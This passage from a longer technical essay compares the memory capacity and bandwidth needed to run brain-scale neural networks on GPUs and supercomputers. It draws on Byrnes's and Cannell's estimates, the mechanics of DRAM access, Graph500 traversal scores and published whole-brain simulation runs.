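Byrnes's main explanation is that a synapse does calculations as well as storing information. If a brain needs one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses that all reflect that fact. His clearest example is the part of the cortex that handles early vision. He thinks it contains hundreds of thousands of small units, each covering a tiny patch of the visual field, and each has to learn separately how to detect edges. An artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Another engineer objects that parallel processors would each need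 their own copy, but an edge detector is so small that a graphics chip can keep the copies in its on-chip memory, where they add little to the traffic from main memory. All the visual areas together are only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally tidy explanation for the rest.

Theoretical work also suggests that a network can recover less information from its synapses than they could hold. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, study model networks that represent each memory as a pattern of active neurons, and count it as stored only if the network settles into that pattern and sustains it. Because many memories share the same synapses, each new one disturbs the others. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* finds that the information per synapse stays constant while a network has few synapses, but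 falls as their number grows beyond a critical point. This supports Byrnes's view that multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can hold overstates memory, but it doesn't show that the overstatement is a thousandfold.

Cannell agrees that the brain probably contains much less information than 100 terabytes, but thinks Byrnes can't take advantage of this because a network that runs efficiently is never also compact. For instance, a program that stores a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network has to use every parameter to find the colour of a single point. Storing the scene as a tree or a look-up table takes far more memory, but lets the program find the point's colour in a few steps. On this view, GPT-3 is a compact network that uses all its parameters all the time, while the brain's language areas do much the same job with a larger network that is mostly idle. Shrinking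 a brain to 10 gigabytes would therefore save memory but require more arithmetic.

Byrnes replies that Cannell's theory seems to predict that GPT-3 needs more arithmetic per thought than the brain does, but his estimates suggest it needs less. He estimates that running GPT-3 forwards once, and then backwards to work out how its parameters should change, takes about 3×10¹¹ operations. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of the cortex does about 3×10¹² during a thought that lasts 0.3 seconds. GPT-3 would then need about a tenth as much arithmetic as that part of the cortex.

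The comparison is too rough to settle this. Cannell notes that GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter on the forward run alone, and puts the two runs together at 8×10¹¹ operations. The brain may also do only 10¹³ operations a second, which would reduce a thought to 3×10¹¹. With these numbers, GPT-3 uses almost three times as many operations as the brain. Byrnes's and Cannell's ratios differ by a factor of about 27, and both rest on plausible inputs.

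Cannell's argument about learning is stronger. The brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth as much language as GPT-3 did. Large networks generally learn more from each example than small ones, so a brain may have many more synapses than it needs for storage because experience is scarce and synapses take few resources. AI companies have plenty of text, but memory is expensive, so they train smaller networks for longer.

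Byrnes moved partway towards this view in 2024. He now pictures the cortex as holding a main model of the world together with a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, each believed only slightly, though experience may strengthen that belief. Once learning is over, the system can discard those that are still unlikely. This would explain why companies often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

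A small store would then be enough for an AI that has finished learning, but Byrnes thinks that real human-level AI must keep learning as it works. He guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve the faint hypotheses, so the system could use a small, compressed store for the rest. It would still need the large store, but could keep it in slower memory. Byrnes has no direct evidence for the 1% figure, and much of his case against a memory bottleneck depends on it. He acknowledges, as one of his main doubts, that human-level AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

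### How often a brain uses a synapse

The engineer's rate of 1,000 reads a second is right for a simulation that advances in fixed steps, which typically updates every neuron and synapse at each step. Zanichelli and colleagues give the usual step as 0.1 milliseconds, which would mean reading the whole store 10,000 times a second, ten times the engineer's figure.

The neurons need constant updating because their voltages keep changing, but a program can leave a synapse's strength in memory until the sending neuron fires. Engineers call this event-driven simulation. It works because a synapse affects the receiving neuron's voltage only when an impulse arrives, since a connection strength multiplied by zero adds nothing. The engineer argues that synapses need constant updating too, because even a neuron that isn't going to fire must consult its synaptic weights to check whether it should. But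 the program keeps a running total of each neuron's voltage, so it only has to compare that total with a threshold.

The rate of reading depends on how often neurons fire, which most estimates put at between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also measures the brain's internal traffic by the number of synapses that transmit a signal each second. Byrnes prefers low estimates of both the number of synapses and the firing rate. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy allows for up to 10¹⁵ synapses, but Byrnes traces that number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to several roundings, all upward. He also thinks 0.1 impulses a second is a better average than 1, because the neurons that fire fast are small and have fewer synapses. He therefore estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second.

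Assuming 0.1 to 2 reads a second instead of 1,000 lowers the engineer's bandwidth requirement by a factor of 500 to 10,000. Reading 2.5 petabytes once a second requires the bandwidth of 1,250 A100s instead of 1.25 million. But each A100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the store would take 31,250 of them. The machine's size is therefore set by memory capacity instead of bandwidth, and it is 40 times smaller than the engineer's.

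Updating the neurons can add more memory traffic than handling synaptic events. At 4 bytes each, the voltages of 86 billion neurons take up 344 gigabytes, and reading and rewriting them every millisecond moves about 690 terabytes a second. If there are 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second at one byte each, they need only 100 terabytes a second. A program can go through the neurons in a fixed order, which lets it use the full memory bandwidth. About 200 H100s could therefore handle the updates, and a machine that holds 100 terabytes of connections would already have 1,250.

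Learning adds some reads too. The variables that track a synapse's recent activity often fade with time, so a program can record when the last impulse arrived and calculate the fading when the next one comes. Some learning rules change a synapse when the receiving neuron fires. In the best-known of these, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, a synapse grows stronger if its impulse arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives shortly after. A program that follows this rule has to visit a synapse when the neuron on either side fires. This roughly doubles the number of visits to each synapse, but the rate is still far below 1,000 a second.

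Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven simulation reduces the computing needed for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, but they also list its drawbacks. Voltages in detailed neuron models change continuously, so programs can't easily treat them as a series of events. In large, densely connected networks with a lot of firing, tracking events may cancel out much of the saving. Most software for graphics processors still lacks the basic operations for event-driven simulation. Someone running a brain model with today's standard tools might therefore face a rate closer to the engineer's.

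### Whether most memories lie dormant

Byrnes has another argument for infrequent reading, which doesn't depend on firing rates. He imagines that Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. Bob can't think of anything until Alice mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the likeness at once. If Bob's brain had been comparing the painting with everything he knew, several times a second, he would have remembered the drawing without help. Byrnes concludes that most of what a brain stores probably stays inactive until something in current thought points to it.

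The story doesn't quite show this, because Bob's brain may have read the right synapses but got too weak a signal from them to recall the memory. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* analyses a network of heavily interconnected neurons that stores each memory as a pattern of firing, spread across many synapses that other memories also use. When a cue reactivates part of a pattern, signals through those synapses can restore the rest. If the cue is too weak, the network may fail to complete the pattern even though signals have passed through some of the synapses that hold it.

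Low firing rates are better evidence for Byrnes's conclusion, at least over short periods. Almost all neurons are silent in any given millisecond, and so are the synapses they feed. The hippocampus model suggests that this is useful, since a network can retrieve more memories when fewer neurons take part in each one. But if most neurons fire about once a second, a brain will have used nearly all of its synapses within several seconds. Memories that stayed unused for hours could be kept on a cheap, slow disk, but synapses that may be needed at any moment have to stay in fast memory. The low rate of use therefore reduces the bandwidth required, but not the amount of fast memory.

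A standard language model, which doesn't imitate neurons, reads all its weights once per token. Speaking at a human pace therefore takes three or four full reads a second, and long private reasoning may take hundreds. These reads come in long consecutive runs, which suit the hardware much better than a brain's scattered synaptic events.

### The requirements compared

The table below combines the disputed storage sizes with four read rates. One read a second is roughly the average rate at which a brain uses its synapses. Ten matches the number of images a person can recognise in a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second for one user makes 100 reads a second, and a simulation with millisecond steps makes 1,000. Each cell gives the required bandwidth, then the number of H100s needed. "C" marks the cells where that number depends on memory capacity rather than bandwidth.

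| Store | 1 read per second | 10 reads per second | 100 reads per second | 1,000 reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 10 GB/s: 1 (C) | 100 GB/s: 1 (C) | 1 TB/s: 1 | 10 TB/s: 3 |
| 100 GB | 100 GB/s: 2 (C) | 1 TB/s: 2 (C) | 10 TB/s: 3 | 100 TB/s: 30 |
| 100 TB | 100 TB/s: 1,250 (C) | 1 PB/s: 1,250 (C) | 10 PB/s: 3,000 | 100 PB/s: 30,000 |
| 2.5 PB | 2.5 PB/s: 31,250 (C) | 25 PB/s: 31,250 (C) | 250 PB/s: 75,000 | 2,500 PB/s: 750,000 |

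In the first two columns, capacity determines the number of chips because both rates are below the 42 full reads a second that an H100 can manage. Going from one read a second to 1,000 multiplies the number of chips by only 24 for the two larger stores. Going from 100 gigabytes to 100 terabytes multiplies it by about 600 at the two lower rates and by 1,000 at the two higher ones. The size of the store therefore matters more than the read rate, but it also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has measured how much a human-level mind must store.

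For a store of 100 gigabytes or less, premise 3 fails even at 1,000 reads a second, because 30 H100s would be enough and a small company could buy them. For a brain-scale store read at a brain's own rate, the 1,250 H100s have 42 times the bandwidth they need, as long as they can stream the data. But synaptic events are scattered, and with the slowdown Mishra estimates for scattered access, the same machine would make 0.4 to 4 reads a second, compared with 0.1 to 2 for a brain.

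## Why scattered reads are slow and how many of them a brain makes

Scattered access wastes bandwidth mainly because of how DRAM delivers data, and a programmer can avoid some of the waste by arranging the data well.

### How DRAM delivers a byte

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in its own cell. The cells form grids called banks, with thousands of cells in each row, and the memory cannot read just one cell. Fetching a single byte takes three steps.

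1. It opens the row that contains the byte. Every cell in the row connects to an amplifier, which senses the charge and holds the result. A row in HBM is about a kilobyte, and opening it takes roughly 15 nanoseconds.
2. It sends a block of fixed size from the open row to the processor. On an H100 the smallest block is 32 bytes, so a program that wants one byte gets 31 others with it. The first block takes another 15 nanoseconds or so to arrive, but further blocks from the same row follow almost at once.
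3. It closes the row. Reading drains the cells, so the amplifiers have to restore the charges, and the wires then need about 15 nanoseconds to settle before the bank can open a different row.

A program that streams its data gets 32 blocks from each row it opens, while a program that reads at random usually gets only one block. A single bank can complete about 22 million random reads a second, or 0.7 gigabytes a second at 32 bytes each.

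The H100 reaches 3,350 gigabytes a second because some of its thousands of memory banks can open rows while others send data. Scattered reads have to queue if many of them need the same bank, but if they fall evenly over the banks, they can probably keep the wires to the processor busy at least half the time. So fetching the 31 unwanted bytes in each block usually wastes more bandwidth than opening and closing rows. A program that uses one byte in 32 gets 3% of the bandwidth, which is inside Mishra's range of 1 to 10%. A program that uses four bytes of each block gets 12.5%, minus any loss from queuing.

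### Many reads at once, or one after another

Two programs can make the same number of scattered reads and run at very different speeds. If all the addresses are available beforehand, a program can issue the reads together, and its speed depends on throughput, the number of reads the memory completes per second. If each read supplies the address of the next, the reads can't overlap, and the program's speed depends on latency, the time each read takes.

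Most of the synaptic events in any one millisecond are independent, so throughput matters first. An H100 can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 105 billion blocks of 32 bytes. At one impulse per neuron per second, a brain-scale network has 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If each event needs its own block, the job takes about 1,000 H100s. Using the data sheet's bandwidth and counting only the useful byte in each block gives 30. Losses at the memory banks might raise the 1,000 to 2,000. But just holding the connections takes 1,250 H100s, so scattered access makes the bandwidth requirement about as large as the capacity requirement.

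To work at this rate, a chip must have many reads in progress at once. On a graphics processor, a read takes several hundred nanoseconds because the request also has to pass through caches and queues. At 500 nanoseconds per read, 105 billion reads a second requires about 50,000 reads in progress at any moment. Graphics processors suit this work because they run many threads (separate strands of a program) simultaneously. In a graph search that NVIDIA ran on H100s, hundreds of thousands of threads could send messages at the same time, compared with hundreds on an ordinary processor.

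Latency is a much smaller problem for a brain simulation. At 100 nanoseconds per read, the slow end of Ma and Patterson's range for DRAM, a chain of reads, each depending on the one before, can make 10,000 steps in a millisecond, the timescale on which neurons work. At 500 nanoseconds it can make 2,000. Messages between computers are slower. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Their paper, *CerebroSim*, reports that one hop across the machine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, which still leaves time for about 900 hops in a millisecond.

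For each impulse, a simulation needs only a few steps that must happen in order: finding where the neuron's connections are stored, reading them, and updating the neurons they lead to. Impulses also take time to travel along nerve fibres, so the computer has some time to finish these steps. In the model that Feng and colleagues simulated, a message is due 76 time steps after the impulse on average, though some are due after a single step.

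Latency would matter more for an AI that reasoned by following one long chain of memory reads, but a brain can't work that way. Only about 200 neurons can respond one after another within a person's reaction time of a fifth of a second. In that time, a computer could follow a chain of two million reads at 100 nanoseconds each.

### Storing synapses so that an impulse needs one jump

The figure of 1,000 H100s assumes that the program fetches every connection strength separately. Programs that work with large networks normally avoid this. The standard layout uses two arrays, as Kogge's *Performance Analysis of a Large Memory Application on Multiple Architectures* describes for graph searches. One array holds the destination of every link, with links from the same point stored next to each other. The other records where each point's list starts and ends.

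In a brain simulation, each list would contain one neuron's outgoing synapses. With 100 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the average is about 1,160 per neuron. Storing a strength and an address takes 6 bytes per synapse, so the list is about 7 kilobytes long and fills several DRAM rows. When the neuron fires, the program jumps once to the start of its list and streams the rest. If each neuron fires once a second, the whole brain needs 86 billion jumps a second, which is less than the 105 billion blocks a single H100 can deliver. Streaming the lists takes 600 terabytes a second, the memory bandwidth of 180 H100s.

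Feng and colleagues point out that the synapses in one list lead to neurons all over memory. The program must change a running total for each of those neurons, so these updates are scattered too. Adding to a four-byte total may require fetching a 32-byte block and writing 32 bytes back.

| Data moved for each synaptic event | Bytes | H100s needed for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Strength alone, streamed | 1 | 30 |
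| Strength alone, fetched separately | 32 | 1,000 |
| Strength and address, streamed | 6 | 180 |
| Strength and address, streamed, plus a scattered update | 70 | 2,100 |

The arrangement in the last row needs 7,500 H100s to hold its connections, at 6 bytes each. Memory capacity therefore still determines the size of the machine, and would until the average firing rate reached about 3.6 impulses a second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. A program that recomputes the wiring instead of storing it needs only 1,250 H100s for capacity but about 1,900 for bandwidth, because it still has to make the scattered updates. In that case bandwidth determines the size, though by a small margin.

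Storing each neuron's incoming synapses together would let the program keep one running total at hand while it went through the list, but it would have to check every synapse at every time step to find out which senders had just fired. That would bring back the 10¹⁷ look-ups a second that event-driven simulation avoids.

A more promising remedy is to keep the running totals in the chip's own SRAM, so that the scattered updates never reach DRAM. Spread over 7,500 H100s, the 344 gigabytes of totals come to 46 megabytes per chip, and an H100 has 50 megabytes of on-chip cache. The totals barely fit, and realistic models need more than one number per neuron. Many also keep separate totals for inputs due at later time steps. If the totals don't fit, the program can first sort the updates by destination and then process the neurons one group at a time. Sorting moves extra data, but mostly in long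 sequential reads and writes.

Two threads may also try to change the same neuron's total at once, and one update may then overwrite the other. Programmers often prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait. Feng and colleagues instead divide the work in advance so that no two threads write to the same place at the same time. They also copy data into HBM shortly before the processor needs it, because most of LineShine's memory is ordinary DRAM.

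### What happens when the network spans many chips

Dividing the neural network among chips loses part of the benefit of storing a neuron's outgoing synapses together. Simulators usually put each synapse on the machine that holds the receiving neuron, so updates stay local and only spikes have to be sent between machines. But this splits each neuron's outgoing synapses across many machines. If a brain's connections were random, spreading a neuron's 1,160 synapses over 1,250 chips would leave about 60% of the chips with one or two each and the rest with none. Each chip would have almost nothing to stream from memory, and each spike would require messages to hundreds of chips.

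Real brains require fewer scattered reads than this because many of their connections are local. A simulator can put neighbouring neurons on the same chip, which keeps more of each list in one piece. The whole-brain model on LineShine runs as about 295,000 processes, each with a share of the neurons. On average, a process sends impulses to about 19,000 others, or 6% of them.

The messages are still too small to use the network efficiently. Feng and colleagues report an average of 357 bytes, while network links approach their full speed only with packets of around 4 to 8 kilobytes. They calculate that a typical message would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth. This is much like fetching a whole DRAM block for one useful byte, and the remedy is also to move more useful data at once. Their program passes messages through intermediate machines, which combine those heading the same way. Impulses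 that aren't due for many steps can be sent early, when the network has spare capacity.

So an estimate based on memory bandwidth alone is too optimistic for a machine with thousands of chips. A fairer estimate would also include the network between them.

### The brain's traffic in traversed edges per second

The Graph500 benchmark comes close to measuring this. It ranks supercomputers by how fast they search a large random graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The program starts at one vertex, follows its edges to all its neighbours, then follows the neighbours' edges, and continues until it has found every vertex it can reach. The score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of edges in the searched part of the graph divided by the time taken.

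In 2015 AI Impacts estimated what a brain would score if it could take the test. A synaptic event carries a signal along one edge of the brain's network, so the score is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. AI Impacts used 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 impulses a second:

(1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS

That is 18 to 640 trillion edges a second. At the same firing rates, a brain-scale network with 100 trillion synapses gives 10 to 200 trillion edges a second.

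AI Impacts chose this measure partly because a brain's communication is easier to count than its arithmetic. Impulses carry nearly all of its long-distance signals, but nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. Communication also seems to take a substantial share of the brain's energy, which AI Impacts estimates to be at least a tenth. AI Impacts interprets the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain down to its connections and impulses.

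The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons, so it could be too low. It also assumes that following an edge is equivalent to delivering an impulse, although the exact timing of an impulse may also carry information. One author expects timing to change the estimate by less than a factor of two, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message.

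Another assumption is that synapses carry impulses as often as the average neuron fires. If Byrnes is right that the fastest-firing neurons have fewer synapses than others, this assumption makes the estimate too high.

AI Impacts also assumes that the shape of the graph makes little difference. The largest benchmark graph of the time had about 2.2 trillion vertices with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts argues that a group of ten interconnected vertices with ten links each is much like one vertex with ninety. It expects the work in a search to grow with the number of edges times its logarithm. By that rule, each edge would take only about 7% more work in the brain's graph of 320 trillion edges than in the benchmark's graph of 35 trillion.

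### What supercomputers score

When AI Impacts made its estimate, the record holder was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 24 trillion TEPS. That was near the bottom of the estimated range for the brain and about a twenty-seventh of its upper end. Later machines have scored much higher in the range. AI Impacts also forecast when traffic on the brain's scale would become cheap.

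| System | Date of score | Trillion TEPS | Edges in the graph | Time for one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | November 2014 | 24 | 35 trillion | 1.5 s |
| Fugaku | June 2025 | 204 | 140.7 trillion | 0.69 s |
| 8,192 H100s | November 2025 | 410 | 35 trillion | 0.09 s |
| Human brain (AI Impacts' estimate) | | 18 to 640 | 180 to 320 trillion | |

Fugaku is a Japanese supercomputer with ordinary processors and no graphics chips. Its score comes from Fixstars' *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* (2025), and the H100 result comes from NVIDIA, which used a commercial cluster in Dallas called eos-dfw. According to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, that cluster was still first in June 2026, while LineShine entered in second place and Fugaku fell to third. In the ranking for arithmetic, LineShine was first and Fugaku ninth, so a machine can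 rank much higher for scattered access than for arithmetic.

Dividing 410 trillion by 8,192 gives 50 billion edges a second for each H100, about half the 105 billion blocks that the chip's memory could deliver. At this rate, 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second would take 2,000 H100s, and AI Impacts' full range would take 360 to 12,800. The 2,000 chips would cost $50 million to $60 million at the price Patel and Singh give. The earlier table gave a similar count, 2,100 chips, from memory bandwidth alone, but the agreement may be partly luck because the benchmark differs from a brain in several ways.

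### How far the benchmark resembles a brain

The biggest difference is that a search program can skip most of the edges and still have them counted in its score. At first, the program goes through the list of each newly reached vertex and marks its neighbours. This becomes wasteful once the search has reached a large part of the graph, because most of the neighbours are already marked. Fast programs then reverse direction. They search the list of each unreached vertex for a neighbour that has just been reached, and move on to the next vertex once they find one. If half of a vertex's 32 neighbours qualify, the program checks only about two of them.

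Other tricks save more work. *Graph Traversal on Tensor Cores* (2026) describes skipping the check for vertices that have no newly reached neighbours. Fixstars lists software to avoid redundant searches and to remove vertices that can't affect the result. These tricks don't lower the score, because the formula counts every edge in the part of the graph that the program searched.

A brain simulation can't take these shortcuts. A search only has to check whether a vertex has any reached neighbour, but a neuron adds up all its inputs, so the program has to process every synapse of every neuron that fires. It also needs each synapse's strength, while the benchmark search treats all edges as equal. Another Graph500 test gives edges different lengths, which would make it a closer match in that respect.

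Searches also have an advantage over brain simulations because they can group more messages together. Kogge describes the simplest program for a cluster, in which every edge leads to two small operations on another machine, and sending the messages takes far longer than carrying out the operations. Faster programs, including NVIDIA's for graphics chips, sort the messages by destination and send many of them together. A search of a random graph finishes in a few rounds, so each round has many messages to group. If the H100 search took eight rounds, each would have covered more than four trillion edges on average. A brain simulation with millisecond steps has only about 0.1 trillion synaptic events to group per step, and it may have to coordinate all its chips a thousand times a second.

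The search also takes only a fraction of a second, whereas a brain runs continuously and changes as it runs. The benchmark doesn't count the time spent preparing the graph, which was nearly two hours for Fugaku's record, according to Graph500's June 2025 list, though the H100 cluster prepared a graph an eighth of the size in 43 seconds. Learning that only adjusts the strengths of existing synapses wouldn't require rebuilding the graph, but growing new synapses would at least require changing the lists.

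Graph size matters less than one might expect. Compared with a brain-scale network, the graph in the H100 run had about a third as many edges, and Fugaku's had 40% more. The 8,192 H100s could probably have held a larger graph, since together they have 655 terabytes of memory, or about 6.5 bytes for each of 100 trillion connections.

Some of the differences make the brain an easier case than the H100 graph. The brain has about 25 times fewer neurons than the graph had vertices, so its scattered updates land in a smaller area of memory. Each neuron also has a longer list of connections to stream. AI Impacts expects a random graph to be particularly hard compared with a brain, because the graph has no neighbourhoods, while many of a brain's connections are local.

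It is hard to say how these differences balance out. If the H100 program followed only a tenth of the edges counted in its score, the cluster would handle 41 trillion edges a second, enough for a brain-scale network whose neurons fire 0.4 times a second on average. That is still within the range AI Impacts used, but it would take 8,192 chips instead of 800. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that large clusters can handle traffic on roughly a brain's scale, but poor evidence for any exact number of chips.

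Software also greatly affects the scores. Kogge found that Blue Gene/Q computers became about 17 times faster per node (a computer within the cluster) over successive rankings, on identical hardware. Fugaku's score rose from 139 trillion to 204 trillion TEPS between Graph500 lists, using the same 152,064 nodes. Fixstars says the team even searched for random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers) that gave good performance. The H100 cluster scored 127 trillion in June 2025 with half as many chips as in November, and its speed per chip rose about 1.6-fold over those five months. Brain simulators have had far less of this competitive tuning, so a low speed from one could reflect its software as much as the memory.

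### Small graphs on single machines

Some single computers have surprisingly high scores. A 64-core server called Tianhe-HNU reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency. At face value, 54 such servers would match 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second and use about 4.5 kilowatts.

But the graph in that test had only 67 million vertices and about a billion edges, and a brain has more than 90,000 times as many synapses as the graph has edges. The server also can't have read every edge counted in its score. Its memory probably delivers no more than half a terabyte a second, or about two bits per counted edge, and identifying one of 67 million vertices takes 26 bits. The score therefore mainly reflects how many edges a good program can avoid reading.

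Scores often fall when the graph grows. An IBM computer with an Nvidia P100 graphics card reached 204 billion TEPS on a graph of a billion edges, but only 42 billion on one 16 times larger, probably because the larger graph did not fit in the card's 16 gigabytes of memory. Other machines slow down less. A prototype node for a Tianhe supercomputer reached 1,166 billion TEPS on a graph of two billion edges and 1,055 billion on one of 17 billion edges.

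Once a graph is too large for one machine, the network becomes the main constraint. In the rankings Kogge analysed, clusters didn't beat the best single machines until they had more than 32 nodes. Beyond that, TEPS rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, with an exponent of 0.92, so doubling the nodes multiplied TEPS by about 1.9. The best clusters had the most bandwidth between nodes.

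The single-machine scores are of little use for judging a 100-terabyte store, but they are relevant to Byrnes's estimate of 10 gigabytes. At one byte per connection, 10 gigabytes holds ten billion connections, fewer than the 17 billion edges in the Tianhe prototype's larger graph. The prototype traversed that graph about 60 times a second on 167 watts. Even if it followed only one edge in ten, it could use every connection six times a second, which is more often than the brain uses its synapses by most estimates.

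## How fast supercomputers run brain-sized networks

Brain simulations test the hardware more directly than graph searches do, because they can't skip connections. Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but no published speed at that size is close to real time. The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, computing time divided by simulated time. At a factor of 10, one second of brain activity takes ten seconds to compute.

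### What happens in one step

Most of these programs use a very simple model of a neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Arriving impulses push the neuron's voltage up or down, and between impulses it drifts back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and each step has three parts.

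1. **Updating the neurons.** The program calculates every neuron's new voltage and notes which neurons fire. It can go through them in order, so this part depends on streaming bandwidth and, if the neuron model is complicated, on arithmetic.
2. **Exchanging impulses.** Each machine tells the others which of its neurons have fired. The messages are tiny, so communication delay and the number of messages matter more than the bandwidth of the links.
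3. **Delivering impulses to synapses.** The receiving machine looks up the synapses of each neuron that fired and adds their strengths to the totals of the receiving neurons. This is the scattered part. Feng and colleagues describe it as limited mainly by memory, since each read leads to very little arithmetic.

Programs overlap these parts where they can. In the Digital Brain, a whole-brain model from Fudan University, each graphics processor handles impulses from its own neurons while it waits for those from neurons on other processors. But no processor starts the next step until all have finished the current one, so each step lasts as long as the slowest processor takes (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*).

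Arithmetic is rarely the problem. LineShine sustained 24 petaflops (24 quadrillion operations a second) during its whole-brain run, about 1% of the 2,198 petaflops it reached on the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). More complex neuron models would raise that percentage. In *CORTEX*, Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) say such models make a simulator look better because each machine has more to calculate for every impulse it exchanges. They prefer to test with simple neurons, which reveal the delays caused by memory and communication.

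### Runs at or near the size of a brain

IBM was the first to reach 100 trillion synapses. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on all 98,304 nodes of Sequoia. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity, in 500 steps of one millisecond, took nearly 13 minutes. The program, Compass, simulated a computer chip that IBM was designing, not a brain. The network consisted of 2.1 billion small cores, each with about 250 neurons and 66,000 synapses, and its long-distance wiring followed a map of the macaque brain. Grouping synapses in small cores probably makes signals easier to deliver than they would be with a real brain's wiring. Wong and colleagues warn that the simulation was not biologically realistic.

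Japan's K computer ran smaller networks in finer steps of 0.1 milliseconds. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists two of these runs. One had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took about 41 minutes per simulated second. The other had 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, but took 322 seconds on fewer nodes. The faster run simulated a layered sheet of cortex, which its software divided into tiles. Connections depended on distance, so most impulses had a short way to go. Differences in wiring and software probably explain much of the nearly eightfold gap in speed, though the neurons may also have fired at different rates.

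The Digital Brain is the fastest published simulation of a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues based its wiring on brain scans of a co-author, Jianfeng Feng, and ran 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. The real-time factor, the number of seconds needed to simulate one second of activity, was 65 when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 at 15 times and 118.8 at 30 times.

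The paper reports 47.8 trillion synapses, but this may overstate the number of connections. Neurons in the model's cortex have 1,000 inputs each, and those in the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, have 100. This adds up to about 24 trillion connections. The published total is twice as large, probably because each connection acts through two types of receptor and is counted once for each. According to the paper, limits on memory and communication bandwidth prevented the use of more realistic numbers of inputs, which can reach 10,000 per neuron.

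Sources also disagree about whether the Digital Brain stores its synapses individually. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) says it does not, but the supplement to the Fudan paper describes a table that records the source, type and weight of every connection. Such a table could have fitted in the graphics processors' combined 224 terabytes of memory, which is about nine bytes for each of 24 trillion connections.

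Fudan's simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, and most of the computing time apparently went on work that has to happen however few neurons fire. When the firing rate rises from 7 to 30 impulses a second, the number of synaptic events more than quadruples, but the computing time less than doubles. Extrapolating down to a nearly silent brain still leaves about 50 seconds of computing per simulated second. Memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain the slowdown. Each graphics processor could read its full 16 gigabytes in about 20 milliseconds, so it could have read everything three times in the 65 milliseconds that each simulated millisecond took.

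Some of that work was communication. In one test by the Fudan team, a network with the brain's wiring ran much more slowly than an artificial one that had the same number of neurons and inputs but connected each small region to only two neighbours.

A 2025 run on Fugaku simulated fewer neurons in more detail. Feng and colleagues describe it as a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes. Each node handled only about 60 neurons, compared with 6 million for each of Fudan's graphics processors. The team reports the simulation's arithmetic speed but not its real-time factor.

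The paper's own whole-brain run on LineShine used 18,432 nodes and took about 2,900 seconds of computing. The paper doesn't report how much brain activity this covered, so we can't calculate a real-time factor to compare with the other runs. The run would have been in real time only if it covered about 48 minutes of activity, which seems unlikely.

| Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
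|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | Sequoia, 98,304 nodes | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| Random cortical network | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | about 2,480 |
| Layered cortical sheet | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | not given |
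| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 V100 graphics processors | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not given |

The real-time factors are only roughly comparable, because a program that uses 0.1-millisecond steps must compute ten times as many steps as one that uses one-millisecond steps for the same simulated time. The K computer's faster run took 32 milliseconds per step, compared with 65 for the Digital Brain, although its real-time factor was five times higher. Longer steps also reduce accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that voltages calculated in one-millisecond steps were off by around 5% after one simulated second.

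### Macaque visual areas and the estimate for JUPITER

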